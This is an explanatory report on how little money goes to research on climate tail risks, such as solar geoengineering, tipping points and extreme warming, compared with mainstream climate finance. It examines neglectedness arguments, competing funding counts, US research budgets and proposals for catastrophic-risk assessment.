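# Spending on Climate Tail Risks Compared with Mainstream Climate Finance, and What It Implies for AI Risk

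## Climate tail risks and how neglect is judged

A climate tail risk is an unlikely climate outcome far worse than the expected one, such as very high warming or the collapse of a major ocean current. The name comes from statistics, where rare extremes lie in the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. Governments, firms and households spend heavily on climate change, but very little of that money is aimed at these extremes, and people who have studied the gap disagree about whether it is a mistake.

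Mainstream climate finance is public and private investment in cutting emissions (mitigation) and in coping with climate change (adaptation). The research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026) puts it above $2 trillion worldwide for 2024 and estimates $2.1 trillion for 2025. Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, received an average of about $44 million a year between 2021 and 2025, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026). That average is about 0.002% of the 2025 estimate for climate finance, or one dollar in 48,000.

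The $44 million is probably an underestimate. SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026) describes its count as conservative in its method notes because it leaves out organisations that do only a little work on the subject. A correction in November 2026 changed the totals slightly, but only a very large error would alter the comparison with mainstream climate finance. Some people see the ratio as plain neglect. Others answer that cutting emissions already lowers the chance of every extreme outcome, that scientists have if anything given extreme warming too much attention, or that funders are right to avoid solar geoengineering.

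### Why future warming is a range

The temperature in 2100 depends partly on future greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on energy prices, technology and elections. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' policies and promises with the goals of the Paris Agreement in its Emissions Gap Report. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the October 2026 edition. Current policies would keep warming below 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, according to a summary by Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report. Countries' pledges would lower this to 2.6°C, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports, and fulfilling every promise, including distant net-zero targets, would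 lower it to 2.1°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, but the previous edition had projected 3.1°C.

UNEP's 2.8°C figure for current policies is a probabilistic upper limit on warming. For its mitigation scenarios, UNEP gives a 66% chance of staying below the stated peak, according to the executive summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If the current-policies figure carries the same odds, as such figures usually do in this series, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of more warming than that, even if emissions are exactly as projected. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives an explicit range of about 2.2°C to 3.4°C under current policies, which extends further above its 2.7°C estimate than below it.

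In April 2026, climate modellers published seven new scenarios for the next round of international assessments. They dropped the old high-emissions pathways as implausible, given cheaper renewables and the climate policies now in place (IntelliNews, *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*). One of the dropped pathways, a coal-heavy future, had led to 4.5°C of warming by 2100. The most hopeful scenario also got worse and now overshoots 1.5°C (Borenstein 2026, *The Worst Climate Future Is Less Likely*). Very high warming this century is therefore more likely to come from the climate responding strongly to emissions than from a coal boom.

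The strength of that response is also uncertain. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In its most recent full assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (*Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback*, 2026). The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least two in three. Its best estimate is 3°C, with at least a 90% chance that the value is between 2°C and 5°C. In *Climate Sensitivity*, the newsletter writer justdean cites these figures along with a prominent dissent by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, who in 2023 estimated 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C.

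Climate sensitivity is more likely to be at least 1.5°C above the best estimate of 3°C than at least 1°C below it. Scientists who carried out a major 2020 assessment, which the IPCC drew on, reported on Skeptical Science a 6–18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C and a less than 5% chance that it falls below 2°C.

Estimates of warming have a long upper tail partly because of how warming is calculated. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide equals the extra heat it traps divided by the extra heat the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms. In round numbers, the doubling traps 4 watts per square metre and the planet sheds 1.33 watts per degree, which gives 3°C. If the planet actually sheds a third of a watt less per degree, warming rises by 1°C to 4°C, but if it sheds a third of a watt more, warming falls by only 0.6°C to 2.4°C. To judge how much of the expected harm lies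 in this upper tail, economists ask whether it is "fat", meaning that the probability of warming falls only slowly as the warming gets more extreme.

### Tipping points and solar geoengineering

Climate change could cause a very bad outcome even without very high temperatures. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the Earth system changes in a self-reinforcing and often irreversible way. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northward, may have one. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks, then returns south at depth. Meltwater and rain dilute the salty water, so less of it sinks. The weakened current then carries less salt north, which leaves the water there even less salty. Past some point, this feedback could cause the circulation to collapse even if warming stopped, which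 would cool northern Europe and shift tropical rain belts.

A September 2026 UNEP report lists the Atlantic circulation among the irreversible tipping points at elevated risk, along with the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026). Nobody knows the circulation's threshold precisely. Moderate warming could in principle cause a collapse, so the probability of extreme warming alone understates the probability of an extreme outcome.

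Solar geoengineering, also called sunlight reflection methods (SRM), means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the planet. In its best-known form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or other carriers would release small reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would lower temperatures but would not remove carbon dioxide.

### What money for the tail can buy

Research on climate tail risks covers extreme warming, tipping points and solar geoengineering, as distinct from general climate science. Funding can pay for learning how bad things could get, for example by narrowing the range for climate sensitivity or working out how much meltwater the Atlantic circulation can absorb. It can also pay for early detection, through instruments moored across the ocean that measure the current year after year and statistical methods that check those measurements for signs of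 an approaching collapse.

Funding for climate tail risks can also go towards preparing a response. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science, gave £57 million to researchers studying solar geoengineering, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The projects include computer modelling, ethics research and, for questions that modelling cannot answer, a few small, controlled outdoor experiments.

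Each of these jobs is more useful when someone is also doing the others. Early warning of a collapse is of limited use to a government with no response ready, and a response is hard to design without knowing roughly how bad the danger is. The $44 million a year goes almost entirely to preparing a response, and it includes investment in a for-profit developer, Stardust Solutions, and grants for advocacy as well as research. The ratio of one dollar in 48,000 fairly measures how small solar geoengineering funding is relative to climate finance, but it doesn't cover what the world spends on learning about extremes or detecting them.

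### Neglectedness and the next dollar

Neglectedness is how little people already spend on a problem relative to its importance. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good, often use it as a clue to what the next dollar would achieve. They reason that funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded field finds only mediocre ones left.

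The usual formula assumes logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of the money does the same amount of good, whether the budget goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Write the total good as k × ln(x), where x is the money already spent and k is a constant for the problem. The next dollar then adds k ÷ x. The constant combines importance, the size of the harm, with solvability, the share of the harm that a given percentage increase in money would remove. So:

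**value of the next dollar ∝ importance × solvability ÷ money already spent**

Suppose a cause has $10 trillion of expected harm and $1 trillion of funding. One subfield accounts for 1% of the harm, or $100 billion, but receives 0.01% of the funding, or $100 million. Assume the two are equally solvable, so that 1% more funding removes 0.01% of the harm in either case. For the whole cause, 1% more funding is $10 billion and prevents $1 billion of harm, a return of 10 cents on the dollar. For the subfield, it is $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm, a return of $10 on the dollar, or 100 times as much. This advantage shrinks as the subfield's funding grows. The return halves at $200 million and falls to that of the whole cause only at $10 billion, when the subfield's share of the funding equals its 1% share of the harm.

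With the real figures, the test is suspiciously easy to pass. If solvability were equal, another dollar for solar geoengineering would do more good than the average dollar of climate spending as long as the technique was relevant to more than 0.002% of expected climate harm, which hardly anyone would dispute. By the same reasoning, a field relevant to 1% of the harm should receive about $21 billion a year. That is more than 400 times what solar geoengineering gets now, and it is hard to see how researchers could spend that much well. The test's result depends almost entirely on whether its assumptions hold, including equal solvability.

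Start-up costs are one reason returns may not be logarithmic. Taken literally, the logarithmic formula gives the first dollar in an empty field unlimited value, but in practice that dollar often buys nothing. The Arctic Stabilization Initiative, which wants to study thinning the clouds that trap heat over the Arctic, has raised $9 million and is seeking $60 million for research that includes field experiments, according to SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*. Paying for a tenth of an experiment does not produce a tenth of its result, so returns rise with money, rather than fall, until a project has enough to run. This objection has less force for solar geoengineering than it once had, because funding in 2021–2025 was more than eight times that of 2011–2015 after inflation, by SRM360's count. But the same growth also reduces the value of further funding. Under logarithmic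 returns, the next dollar is now worth about an eighth of what it was worth in the earlier period.

Solvability may also be low. The history of climate sensitivity estimates is some evidence of this, at least for learning how bad warming could get. In 1979 a US expert panel's Charney Report gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. More than forty years later, the IPCC's range is 2.5°C to 4°C. The range is half as wide, but the upper end, where the tail risk lies, fell by only half a degree. This comparison somewhat understates the progress. As *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* points out, the 1979 range came from two early models, while the present one draws on observations, the historical record and ancient climates, and deserves a good deal more trust. Even so, if a given percentage increase in funding for tail research removes only a hundredth as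 much of the harm as the same increase does elsewhere, the hundredfold advantage in the worked example disappears.

A field's small budget may partly reflect good reasons not to fund it, since well-informed people may have considered it and declined. For solar geoengineering, a common reason is moral hazard, or mitigation deterrence, the worry that the prospect of a fallback weakens efforts to cut emissions. If research did more harm than good, solvability would be negative, and neglect would make the next dollar more harmful.

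Funders also stay away from some fields for reasons unrelated to the field's worth. Private sources supplied more than $1.2 trillion of climate finance in 2024, according to Climate Policy Initiative, including $332 billion that households spent on electric cars, heat pumps, small-scale renewables and similar purchases. Investors mostly want a return, and households get something they can use. Research on when the Atlantic circulation might fail offers them neither, because the knowledge benefits everyone and researchers can charge almost no one for it. The absence of private money is therefore weak evidence against such research. Reluctance among science agencies and foundations would be stronger evidence, because they exist partly to pay for work that markets don't fund.

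## What is spent on climate change and on its worst cases

The ratio of one dollar in 48,000 is based on figures from two organisations that count very different things. Climate Policy Initiative adds up investments, most of them in equipment that someone will own and use, while SRM360 adds up grants and other payments to universities, charities and a few companies.

### What counts as climate finance

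Mainstream climate finance totaled $2,008 billion in 2024, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), Climate Policy Initiative's latest annual survey. Mitigation received $1,907 billion, adaptation received $64 billion, and $36 billion went to projects that do both, such as restoring mangroves, which store carbon and hold back floods. The survey team estimates that the total rose 2.5% in 2025, to about $2,060 billion. This estimate is less certain because only five of the survey's 22 datasets were complete for 2025. For most of the total, the team applied growth rates from other sources or projected from earlier years.

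Nine-tenths of climate finance in 2024 went into energy, transport and buildings. Battery electric vehicles accounted for nearly $400 billion, about a fifth of the total. Commercial banks and investment firms provided $572 billion and companies provided $327 billion, mostly in the hope of a profit.

Some counting rules make the total larger than a reader might expect. The survey includes the full price of an electric car, although many buyers would otherwise have bought a petrol one. The International Energy Agency counts only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle. It estimates $312 billion for transport in 2024, while Abraham and colleagues estimate $492 billion on a comparable basis.

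Other rules lower the total. The methodology in Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) excludes nuclear power, plug-in hybrids, the resale of existing assets and most power lines. The 2026 survey gives separate, provisional estimates for power grids, metro systems and household adaptation. Including them would raise the 2024 total to about $2.25 trillion.

The most important exclusion here is research and development for new technologies. Climate Policy Initiative omits it to avoid double counting, because manufacturers recover those costs in the price of the solar panel or battery. Research on climate sensitivity or the Atlantic circulation mostly falls outside the survey too, since it neither cuts emissions nor protects anyone directly. The ratio of one dollar in 48,000 therefore compares two largely separate sets of spending, and is not the share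 of a single climate budget that goes to tail risks.

### Who pays for solar geoengineering

SRM360 has found $267 million of funding for solar geoengineering from 2007 to 2025, of which $214 million came in the last five years. Funding over those five years averaged $44 million a year after adjusting for inflation. Staff compile the figures from grant databases, tax filings, press reports and information that organisations share privately, according to the method notes to its *SRM Funding Tracker*. When they know only the total for a group of funders or recipients, they divide it evenly among the group.

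Philanthropists supplied $102 million of the $267 million in solar geoengineering funding that SRM360 has found, governments $87.5 million and commercial investors $77.5 million. Nearly all the commercial money went to Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up that has raised $75 million, or 28% of the $267 million. It received $15 million in 2023 from Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defence agencies, and the rest in a 2025 funding round. Without Stardust, the total for 2021–2025 falls to $139 million, or about $28 million a year, and some of that paid for advocacy and public outreach. This lower figure is the better starting point for estimating what the world spends on open research into solar geoengineering.

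The field also depends on very few funders. They have committed another $154 million from 2026 onwards, which brings the total to $421 million. Four sources account for 57% of that total: Stardust's investors, the UK government ($64.2 million), and two private foundations, Quadrature Climate Foundation and the Simons Foundation ($50 million each). China has publicly reported only $1.8 million. SRM360 checked whether any funding came from fossil fuel interests, which some critics suspect of wanting an excuse to delay decarbonisation, and found none.

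Philanthropists account for $101 million of the $154 million committed from 2026 onward, and the UK government for almost all the rest. Spread evenly to 2030, the total would come to about $31 million a year. That is less than the recent average, but it is a poor forecast of spending because it includes no venture capital and funders will presumably announce more commitments.

### Why another count comes out lower

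*Who Funds and Who Pays*, by Sanborn and Sapinski, reports just over $128 million in solar geoengineering funding for 2020–2025. Annual funding rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. The report's publisher, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, is a German political foundation that wants this funding to end.

Much of the gap between this and SRM360's $214 million comes from Stardust, which announced its $60 million round a month after Sanborn and Sapinski stopped collecting data in September 2025. They also used only public sources, searched mainly in English, and could put a value on just 64 of the 185 grants and other payments they identified.

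The paper suggests that the real amount is at least three to four times higher, or roughly $380 million to $510 million. That looks too high. Scaling up in proportion to the missing payments gives about $370 million, assuming the undisclosed payments are as large on average as the disclosed ones. They are probably smaller, because large grants are more likely to be announced in a press release. SRM360 had private information from funders and still found much less.

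The two counts also seem to assign the same British money to different years. Sanborn and Sapinski record more than $55 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2025. SRM360's figures imply that the whole UK government had spent only about $15 million by the end of that year, with another $49 million to come. A grant announced in 2025 and paid out over several years would produce this difference. Adding Stardust's $60 million to the Böll count gives $188 million, which is close to SRM360's total partly by coincidence.

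Sanborn and Sapinski criticise SRM360 for not stating the sources of its dollar values, and for counting whole payments to organisations that work on solar geoengineering only part of the time. According to SRM360's method notes, staff try to count only the share of each payment that goes to solar geoengineering, which partly answers the second criticism. In some cases, though, they let the organisation declare that share itself, and outsiders can't easily check it.

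*The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)*, an older count from the German Environment Agency, lists 59 projects that began between 2007 and August 2024. Its country totals add up to about €164 million, and about 71% of the funding was private. By SRM360's figures, philanthropists and investors together supplied 67% of the money up to 2025. The three counts differ on individual years and on what they include in the field, but all put the total since 2007 or 2020 in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

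### Tipping points and extreme warming

The largest clearly labelled sum for tipping points also comes from ARIA. Its early-warning programme began in 2025 with £81 million and now has £114 million, according to ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points*. The £33 million increase roughly equals a year of worldwide funding for solar geoengineering.

ARIA wants a basic working system by 2030 that can warn of a tipping point in the North Atlantic subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents south of Greenland that is closely linked to the Atlantic circulation. Researchers would combine cheap ocean sensors with forecasting models, some built with AI. The agency chose the gyre partly because it might reach its tipping point within decades, soon enough to affect decisions governments are making now. Applications for the programme's second phase closed on 2 December 2026.

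The £114 million is about $155 million at the exchange rate SRM360 uses for ARIA's other climate programme, or $31 million a year over five years. The European Union and national science agencies also fund work on tipping points, usually within broader research programmes, so total spending on the field is at least $31 million a year.

ARIA's other climate programme, on cooling the planet, has a budget of £57 million. SRM360's count includes only part of this money, because ARIA has not yet allocated all of it and some goes to related ideas such as thickening sea ice, which SRM360 excludes.

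Spending on extreme-warming research is the hardest part of the tail to estimate. Scientists who study the upper end of climate sensitivity use the same satellites, climate models and records of ancient climates as their colleagues, and budgets list satellites and laboratories rather than research questions. US agencies reported spending about $4 billion on research into global environmental change in fiscal year 2023. If 5% of that went to studying extreme warming, it would be $200 million, more than twice the combined yearly figure for solar geoengineering and ARIA's tipping-point programme. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true share could be much higher or lower. With this much uncertainty, neither $44 million nor $75 million is a reliable estimate of the world's spending on tail research.

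### Four yardsticks

The choice of denominator changes the result even more. Besides all climate finance, there are at least three reasonable candidates.

Abraham and colleagues classify $134 billion of the $2,008 billion in climate finance in 2024 as grants, which the giver does not expect back. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts 2024 giving by foundations and individuals to climate mitigation at between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, a range with a midpoint of about $15 billion. Foundations alone appear to account for about $6 billion, the figure in ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. The US government's $4 billion is an example of spending on public climate research.

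| Compared with | Yearly amount | Solar geoengineering ($44 million a year) | Solar geoengineering plus ARIA's tipping-point programme ($75 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, 2024 | $2,008 billion | 0.002%, or 1 in 46,000 | 0.004%, or 1 in 27,000 |
| Climate finance given as grants, 2024 | $134 billion | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000 | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,800 |
| Climate mitigation philanthropy, 2024 | about $15 billion | 0.3%, or 1 in 340 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
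| US federal global change research, 2023 | about $4 billion | 1.1%, or 1 in 90 | 1.9%, or 1 in 53 |

Solar geoengineering's share of spending is about 500 times smaller when measured against all climate finance than against the US research budget. This changes the result of the neglectedness test. A field relevant to 1% of expected climate harm would deserve about $20 billion a year based on all climate finance, $1.3 billion based on grants, $150 million based on philanthropy and $40 million based on US research. Solar geoengineering is severely underfunded by the first measure but already has slightly more than its share by the last.

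The last two rows overstate solar geoengineering's share, however, because they compare money from every source with money from only one. Even if philanthropists gave their whole $102 million in the past five years, that would be about $20 million a year, or one dollar in 740 of climate philanthropy. The US government has spent about $26 million on solar geoengineering since 2007. Even if it spent all of that in the past five years, that would be about $5 million a year, or one dollar in 770 of the federal research total. Solar geoengineering therefore gets at most about 0.14% of either total, which is still about 60 times its share of all climate finance.

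### Why investment is a poor yardstick for research

Investors and lenders expect to get most of the $2 trillion back. A bank that lends $100 million to a wind farm adds $100 million to climate finance, and if the wind farm repays the loan with interest, the bank has given up nothing. A government that spends $100 million on ocean instruments does not get the money back. Treating the two sums as equal sacrifices greatly overstates what the world gives up to cut emissions.

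Electric cars show the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a household buys one for $40,000 instead of a similar petrol car for $36,000. Climate finance rises by $40,000, but the household would have spent $36,000 on a car anyway, so it has paid only $4,000 extra. It may recover that within a few years because charging costs less than petrol.

Funders also could not move this money into research. If nobody had built the wind farm, the bank would have lent to a warehouse or a gas plant instead of paying for a better estimate of climate sensitivity. By contrast, the people in charge of a foundation's climate programme or a science agency's budget could choose between a study of extreme warming and something else.

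Investment totals can also change when effort doesn't. Solar power cost about 90% less per unit of electricity in 2024 than in 2010, so the same spending now buys far more of it. If prices fell further and climate finance shrank as a result, tail research would look better funded by comparison, even if its own funding stayed the same.

The $2 trillion measures how much of the economy is shifting towards lower emissions, and it may suit an argument about how seriously the world takes climate change overall. Research budgets and philanthropy are better comparisons for judging whether research on climate tail risks is neglected. Grants fall in between, because many of them pay for equipment and construction. Solar geoengineering is a small field even compared with research budgets and philanthropy. It is unclear whether tail research as a whole is small, because the amount that general climate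 science spends on extremes is unknown.

### US climate research funding in late 2026

Much of that general climate science depends on the US government, whose budget is in dispute. In January 2026, Congress passed a spending law that rejected most of the deep cuts President Trump had requested for fiscal year 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept roughly the same budget, while NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) received less than the year before.

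The White House asked for deep cuts again for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, compared the request with the bill that a House committee released in May:

| Budget | 2026 | White House request for 2027 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA's research office | $634 million | $0 | $620 million |
| NASA Earth science | $2,153 million | $1,021 million | $1,325 million |
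| NSF, all sciences | $8,750 million | $3,963 million | $7,000 million |

The Senate's more generous draft, released in November, would keep NOAA's research office and hold funding for the three agencies level or raise it slightly, according to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather* (Gerard, 2026). NSF would get about $8.83 billion.

These disputes involve far more money than any programme devoted to climate tail risks. The House bill would cut NASA Earth science by $828 million in one year, almost twice SRM360's total for solar geoengineering spending and commitments since 2007. A cut of that size could slow research on extreme warming more than ARIA's programme advances research on tipping points. It would also raise solar geoengineering's share of climate research spending even if its funding did not change, which is another reason to be careful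 with ratios.

The administration has also targeted particular facilities. The White House said it planned to "break up" the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, a major centre for climate modelling, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In June 2026 NSF was dismantling the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $386 million network of ocean instruments, and members of Congress demanded that it stop (Hammerschlag, 2026, *Lawmakers fight to stop the Trump administration's dismantling of a $386M ocean*). Congress intervened later that month to save the network (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*). The network has included instruments in the Irminger Sea off Greenland, part of the same gyre that ARIA wants to monitor.

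In early December 2026 the agencies were running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and the House and Senate had not agreed on final figures. Even if Congress approves generous funding, the agencies might not spend it as intended. Members of Congress increasingly worry that agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend money they have already received, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate's draft would require agencies to report more about their spending plans.

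## The case that the worst cases are underfunded

People who think the world neglects climate tail risks usually begin with how careful people handle danger in other fields, rather than with the ratio of one dollar in 48,000. An engineer designing a bridge works out what load would bring it down, and a bank regulator checks whether a bank would survive a crash. Proponents think climate scientists have put too little effort into studying the equivalent worst cases.

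### The Climate Endgame agenda

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make this case most fully in *Climate Endgame*. They ask whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, a question they consider dangerously underexplored. As evidence, they cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) discussed extreme health effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict at any length. They also cite counts of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports, though critics interpret these counts differently.

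One argument for studying the worst cases is that some decision rules depend on them. The minimax rule picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a coastal city can build a cheap sea wall or a strong one. Counting construction and flood damage together, the cheap wall costs $2 billion if seas rise as expected and $10 billion in the worst case, while the strong wall costs $3 billion and $5 billion. Minimax favours the strong wall. But if the worst case has a 5% chance, the cheap wall costs less on average, at $2.4 billion against $3.1 billion. If researchers then find that the cheap wall's worst case would cost $40 billion, its average cost rises to $3.9 billion and the strong wall is better under both rules.

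Minimax, which chooses the policy with the least bad worst case, suits climate risk because it needs no probabilities, and Kemp and colleagues stress that nobody can assign these objectively. Averages are also sensitive to extremes. In the studies they cite, the estimated effect of tipping points ranges from a 10% chance of doubling the social cost of carbon (the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide) to an eightfold increase in the optimal carbon price.

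Knowledge of the worst cases would also help governments judge emergency measures. Stratospheric aerosol injection might have a better typical outcome than unchecked warming but a worse worst case, because stopping it suddenly would cause rapid warming. Governments cannot weigh that trade-off without studying the worst cases of both. Kemp and colleagues also suggest a treaty under which countries' commitments would tighten when early-warning signs of abrupt change appear.

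Their last reason is that frightening findings can move people to act, as research on nuclear winter did in the 1980s. This argument is weaker. They acknowledge that studies comparing fearful and hopeful messages give mixed results, and research might just as well show that a feared outcome is very unlikely.

"Climate Endgame" describes several routes to catastrophe. Climate change could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Smaller shocks to food, finance and politics could combine, much as failures spread between banks in 2007–2008. A damaged climate could also leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. On food, the paper cites an estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production in the top four maize-producing regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

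Modelling in "Climate Endgame" suggests that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. The projection assumes fairly high emissions and population growth, with 2.8°C of warming by about 2070. It is pessimistic, because UNEP expects warming under current policies to stay below 2.8°C until at least 2100.

Kemp and colleagues define their terms because writers on climate catastrophe often leave them vague:

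| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
| Global catastrophic risk | The same, but for a loss of 25% |
| Extinction risk | The probability of human extinction within a given period |
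| Endgame territory | Levels of warming and social fragility likely enough to make climate change a plausible and significant contributor to extinction risk |

With just over 8 billion people alive, losing more than 10% of the population would mean more than 800 million deaths, and losing more than 25% would mean more than 2 billion. Kemp and colleagues call these thresholds partly arbitrary, with 10% marking a loss that has historical precedent and 25% marking one that doesn't.

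These terms cover outcomes of very different likelihood. Climate Action Tracker's range for warming under current policies goes up to about 3.4°C, so "extreme climate change" in this sense is not especially unlikely. The death of a tenth of humanity is presumably much less likely. Kemp and colleagues do not estimate how likely 3°C of warming is to lead to such a loss, but they want researchers to study this, among other questions.

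Their agenda has four parts:

1. **Extreme states of the Earth system.** Researchers would map the long-term results of very high warming and of crossing tipping points. One modelling study found that about 2°C of warming could trigger irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and that 6°C to 9°C could eventually add more than 40 metres to sea level from East Antarctica.
2. **Mass illness and death.** This covers famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects and other carriers, including what happens when several strike together.
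3. **Fragile societies.** Researchers would study how damage spreads through trade, finance and politics, and how governments' responses could make it worse.
4. **Integrated catastrophe assessments.** These would combine the other three with dangers such as new weapons, and test models of the world economy against standard disaster scenarios.

Only the first part resembles the tail research that existing funding counts are meant to cover. The rest belongs largely to public health, history, political science and economics. Spending on solar geoengineering and early warning is therefore a poor guide to how well funded most of the agenda is. Kemp and colleagues call for more research money but do not say how much.

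### What became of the request to the IPCC

Kemp and colleagues also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. None of its 14 special reports had covered the subject, and they hoped one would stimulate research, as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had. In a later letter, Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus favours the lowest common denominator. They still wanted it to do the work because few other bodies have its legitimacy.

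Governments did not agree to a special report on tipping points when they met in January 2024 to plan the IPCC's current round of assessments. The topic was among the most popular for an additional special report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Argentina and Spain supported it, and the Netherlands and Denmark wanted to combine it with the risks of temporarily exceeding temperature targets. Many other countries preferred a report on adaptation, while the United States and China wanted no additional report. Governments kept only the special report on cities that they had already promised.

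Supporters did get a chapter in the IPCC's next assessment of physical climate science, on abrupt changes, tipping points and events of low likelihood but high impact. According to the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026), it will cover critical thresholds, early-warning signs, reversibility and the consequences for the climate. Another chapter will include the physical effects of solar geoengineering. Together, the two chapters address much of the first part of the Climate Endgame agenda, but they do not cover mass death or the collapse of societies.

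Those subjects could still enter the IPCC's volume on impacts. In November 2025 the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) and the IPCC brought specialists together in Paris to prepare for the new assessment. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026) reports that participants asked for a way to work out how a tipping point would cause regional harm, and when a fragile society would collapse instead of absorbing the shock. The IPCC does not have to follow their recommendations. It plans to finish the whole assessment by late 2029, seven years after Kemp and colleagues made their request.

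The Paris participants also wanted to drop the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact" because it implies that scientists have assessed the probability and found it low. For many of these events, nobody knows the probability. If someone dismisses such events as remote, people who think the worst cases are neglected can reasonably reply that the research needed to justify that confidence does not exist.

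### Calls for a global risk assessment

In *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026) propose going beyond the IPCC. They point out that no international body has ever commissioned a global assessment of climate risks, and argue that the IPCC concentrates on what scientists know with the most confidence. A risk assessment would start with an outcome people want to avoid and examine how its likelihood changes with time and emissions.

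Stott and colleagues use London as an example. The suggested limit for the city's flood defences is five metres of sea level rise, and in a plausible worst case the sea would rise more than that by 2150. They cannot give a precise probability for this, but they think a city would still benefit from knowing roughly when the danger becomes serious and how much lower emissions would reduce it. They suggest that the UN Secretary-General appoint a climate risk council, funded by willing governments, which could produce a quick first assessment and update it about every five years.

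Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have made a similar proposal. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, regulators made financial firms write recovery plans for threats to their survival. In *Parasol Lost*, a report from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026) call on governments to do the same for the climate. Realistic risk assessments would go directly to heads of government and national security councils, and a new Planetary Stability Board would help turn Earth science into policy. They also call for research into "emergency brakes", including solar geoengineering, to compare the dangers of using them with those of unchecked warming.

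The actuaries' urgency comes partly from their view that climate sensitivity is probably near the top of the IPCC's range. If they are right, very damaging warming is the expected outcome rather than a tail risk. Their proposals for managing risk apply even if sensitivity is lower, just as a bank needs a recovery plan that it will probably never use.

### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

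*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors, 2023) argues that funders can spend heavily on a problem while overlooking a good way of solving it, so donors should ask how much money a particular solution receives. By this argument, some ways of addressing climate change could still be neglected, even though climate change as a whole receives a great deal of money.

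She gives nuclear war as an example. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and a resulting nuclear winter. Only a small fraction of that goes to research on producing food without sunlight, which could save many people if prevention failed. Climate funding is closely parallel, with most of the money going to preventing warming and very little to preparing for the possibility that prevention fails or the climate proves unusually sensitive.

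Linsefors's climate example was wrong, however. She wrote that only a few organisations worked on preserving rainforests, but a commenter on her post replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded areas of climate philanthropy, and recalled that conservation philanthropy is larger than all climate philanthropy. Her logic still holds, but the mistake shows the risk of judging neglect by impression, especially for research on extreme warming, where nobody has a reliable funding total.

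Her argument can also make any solution look neglected if the solution is defined narrowly enough. If the world divided its $2 trillion of climate finance equally among 100,000 solutions, each would get $20 million, less than half of what solar geoengineering receives.

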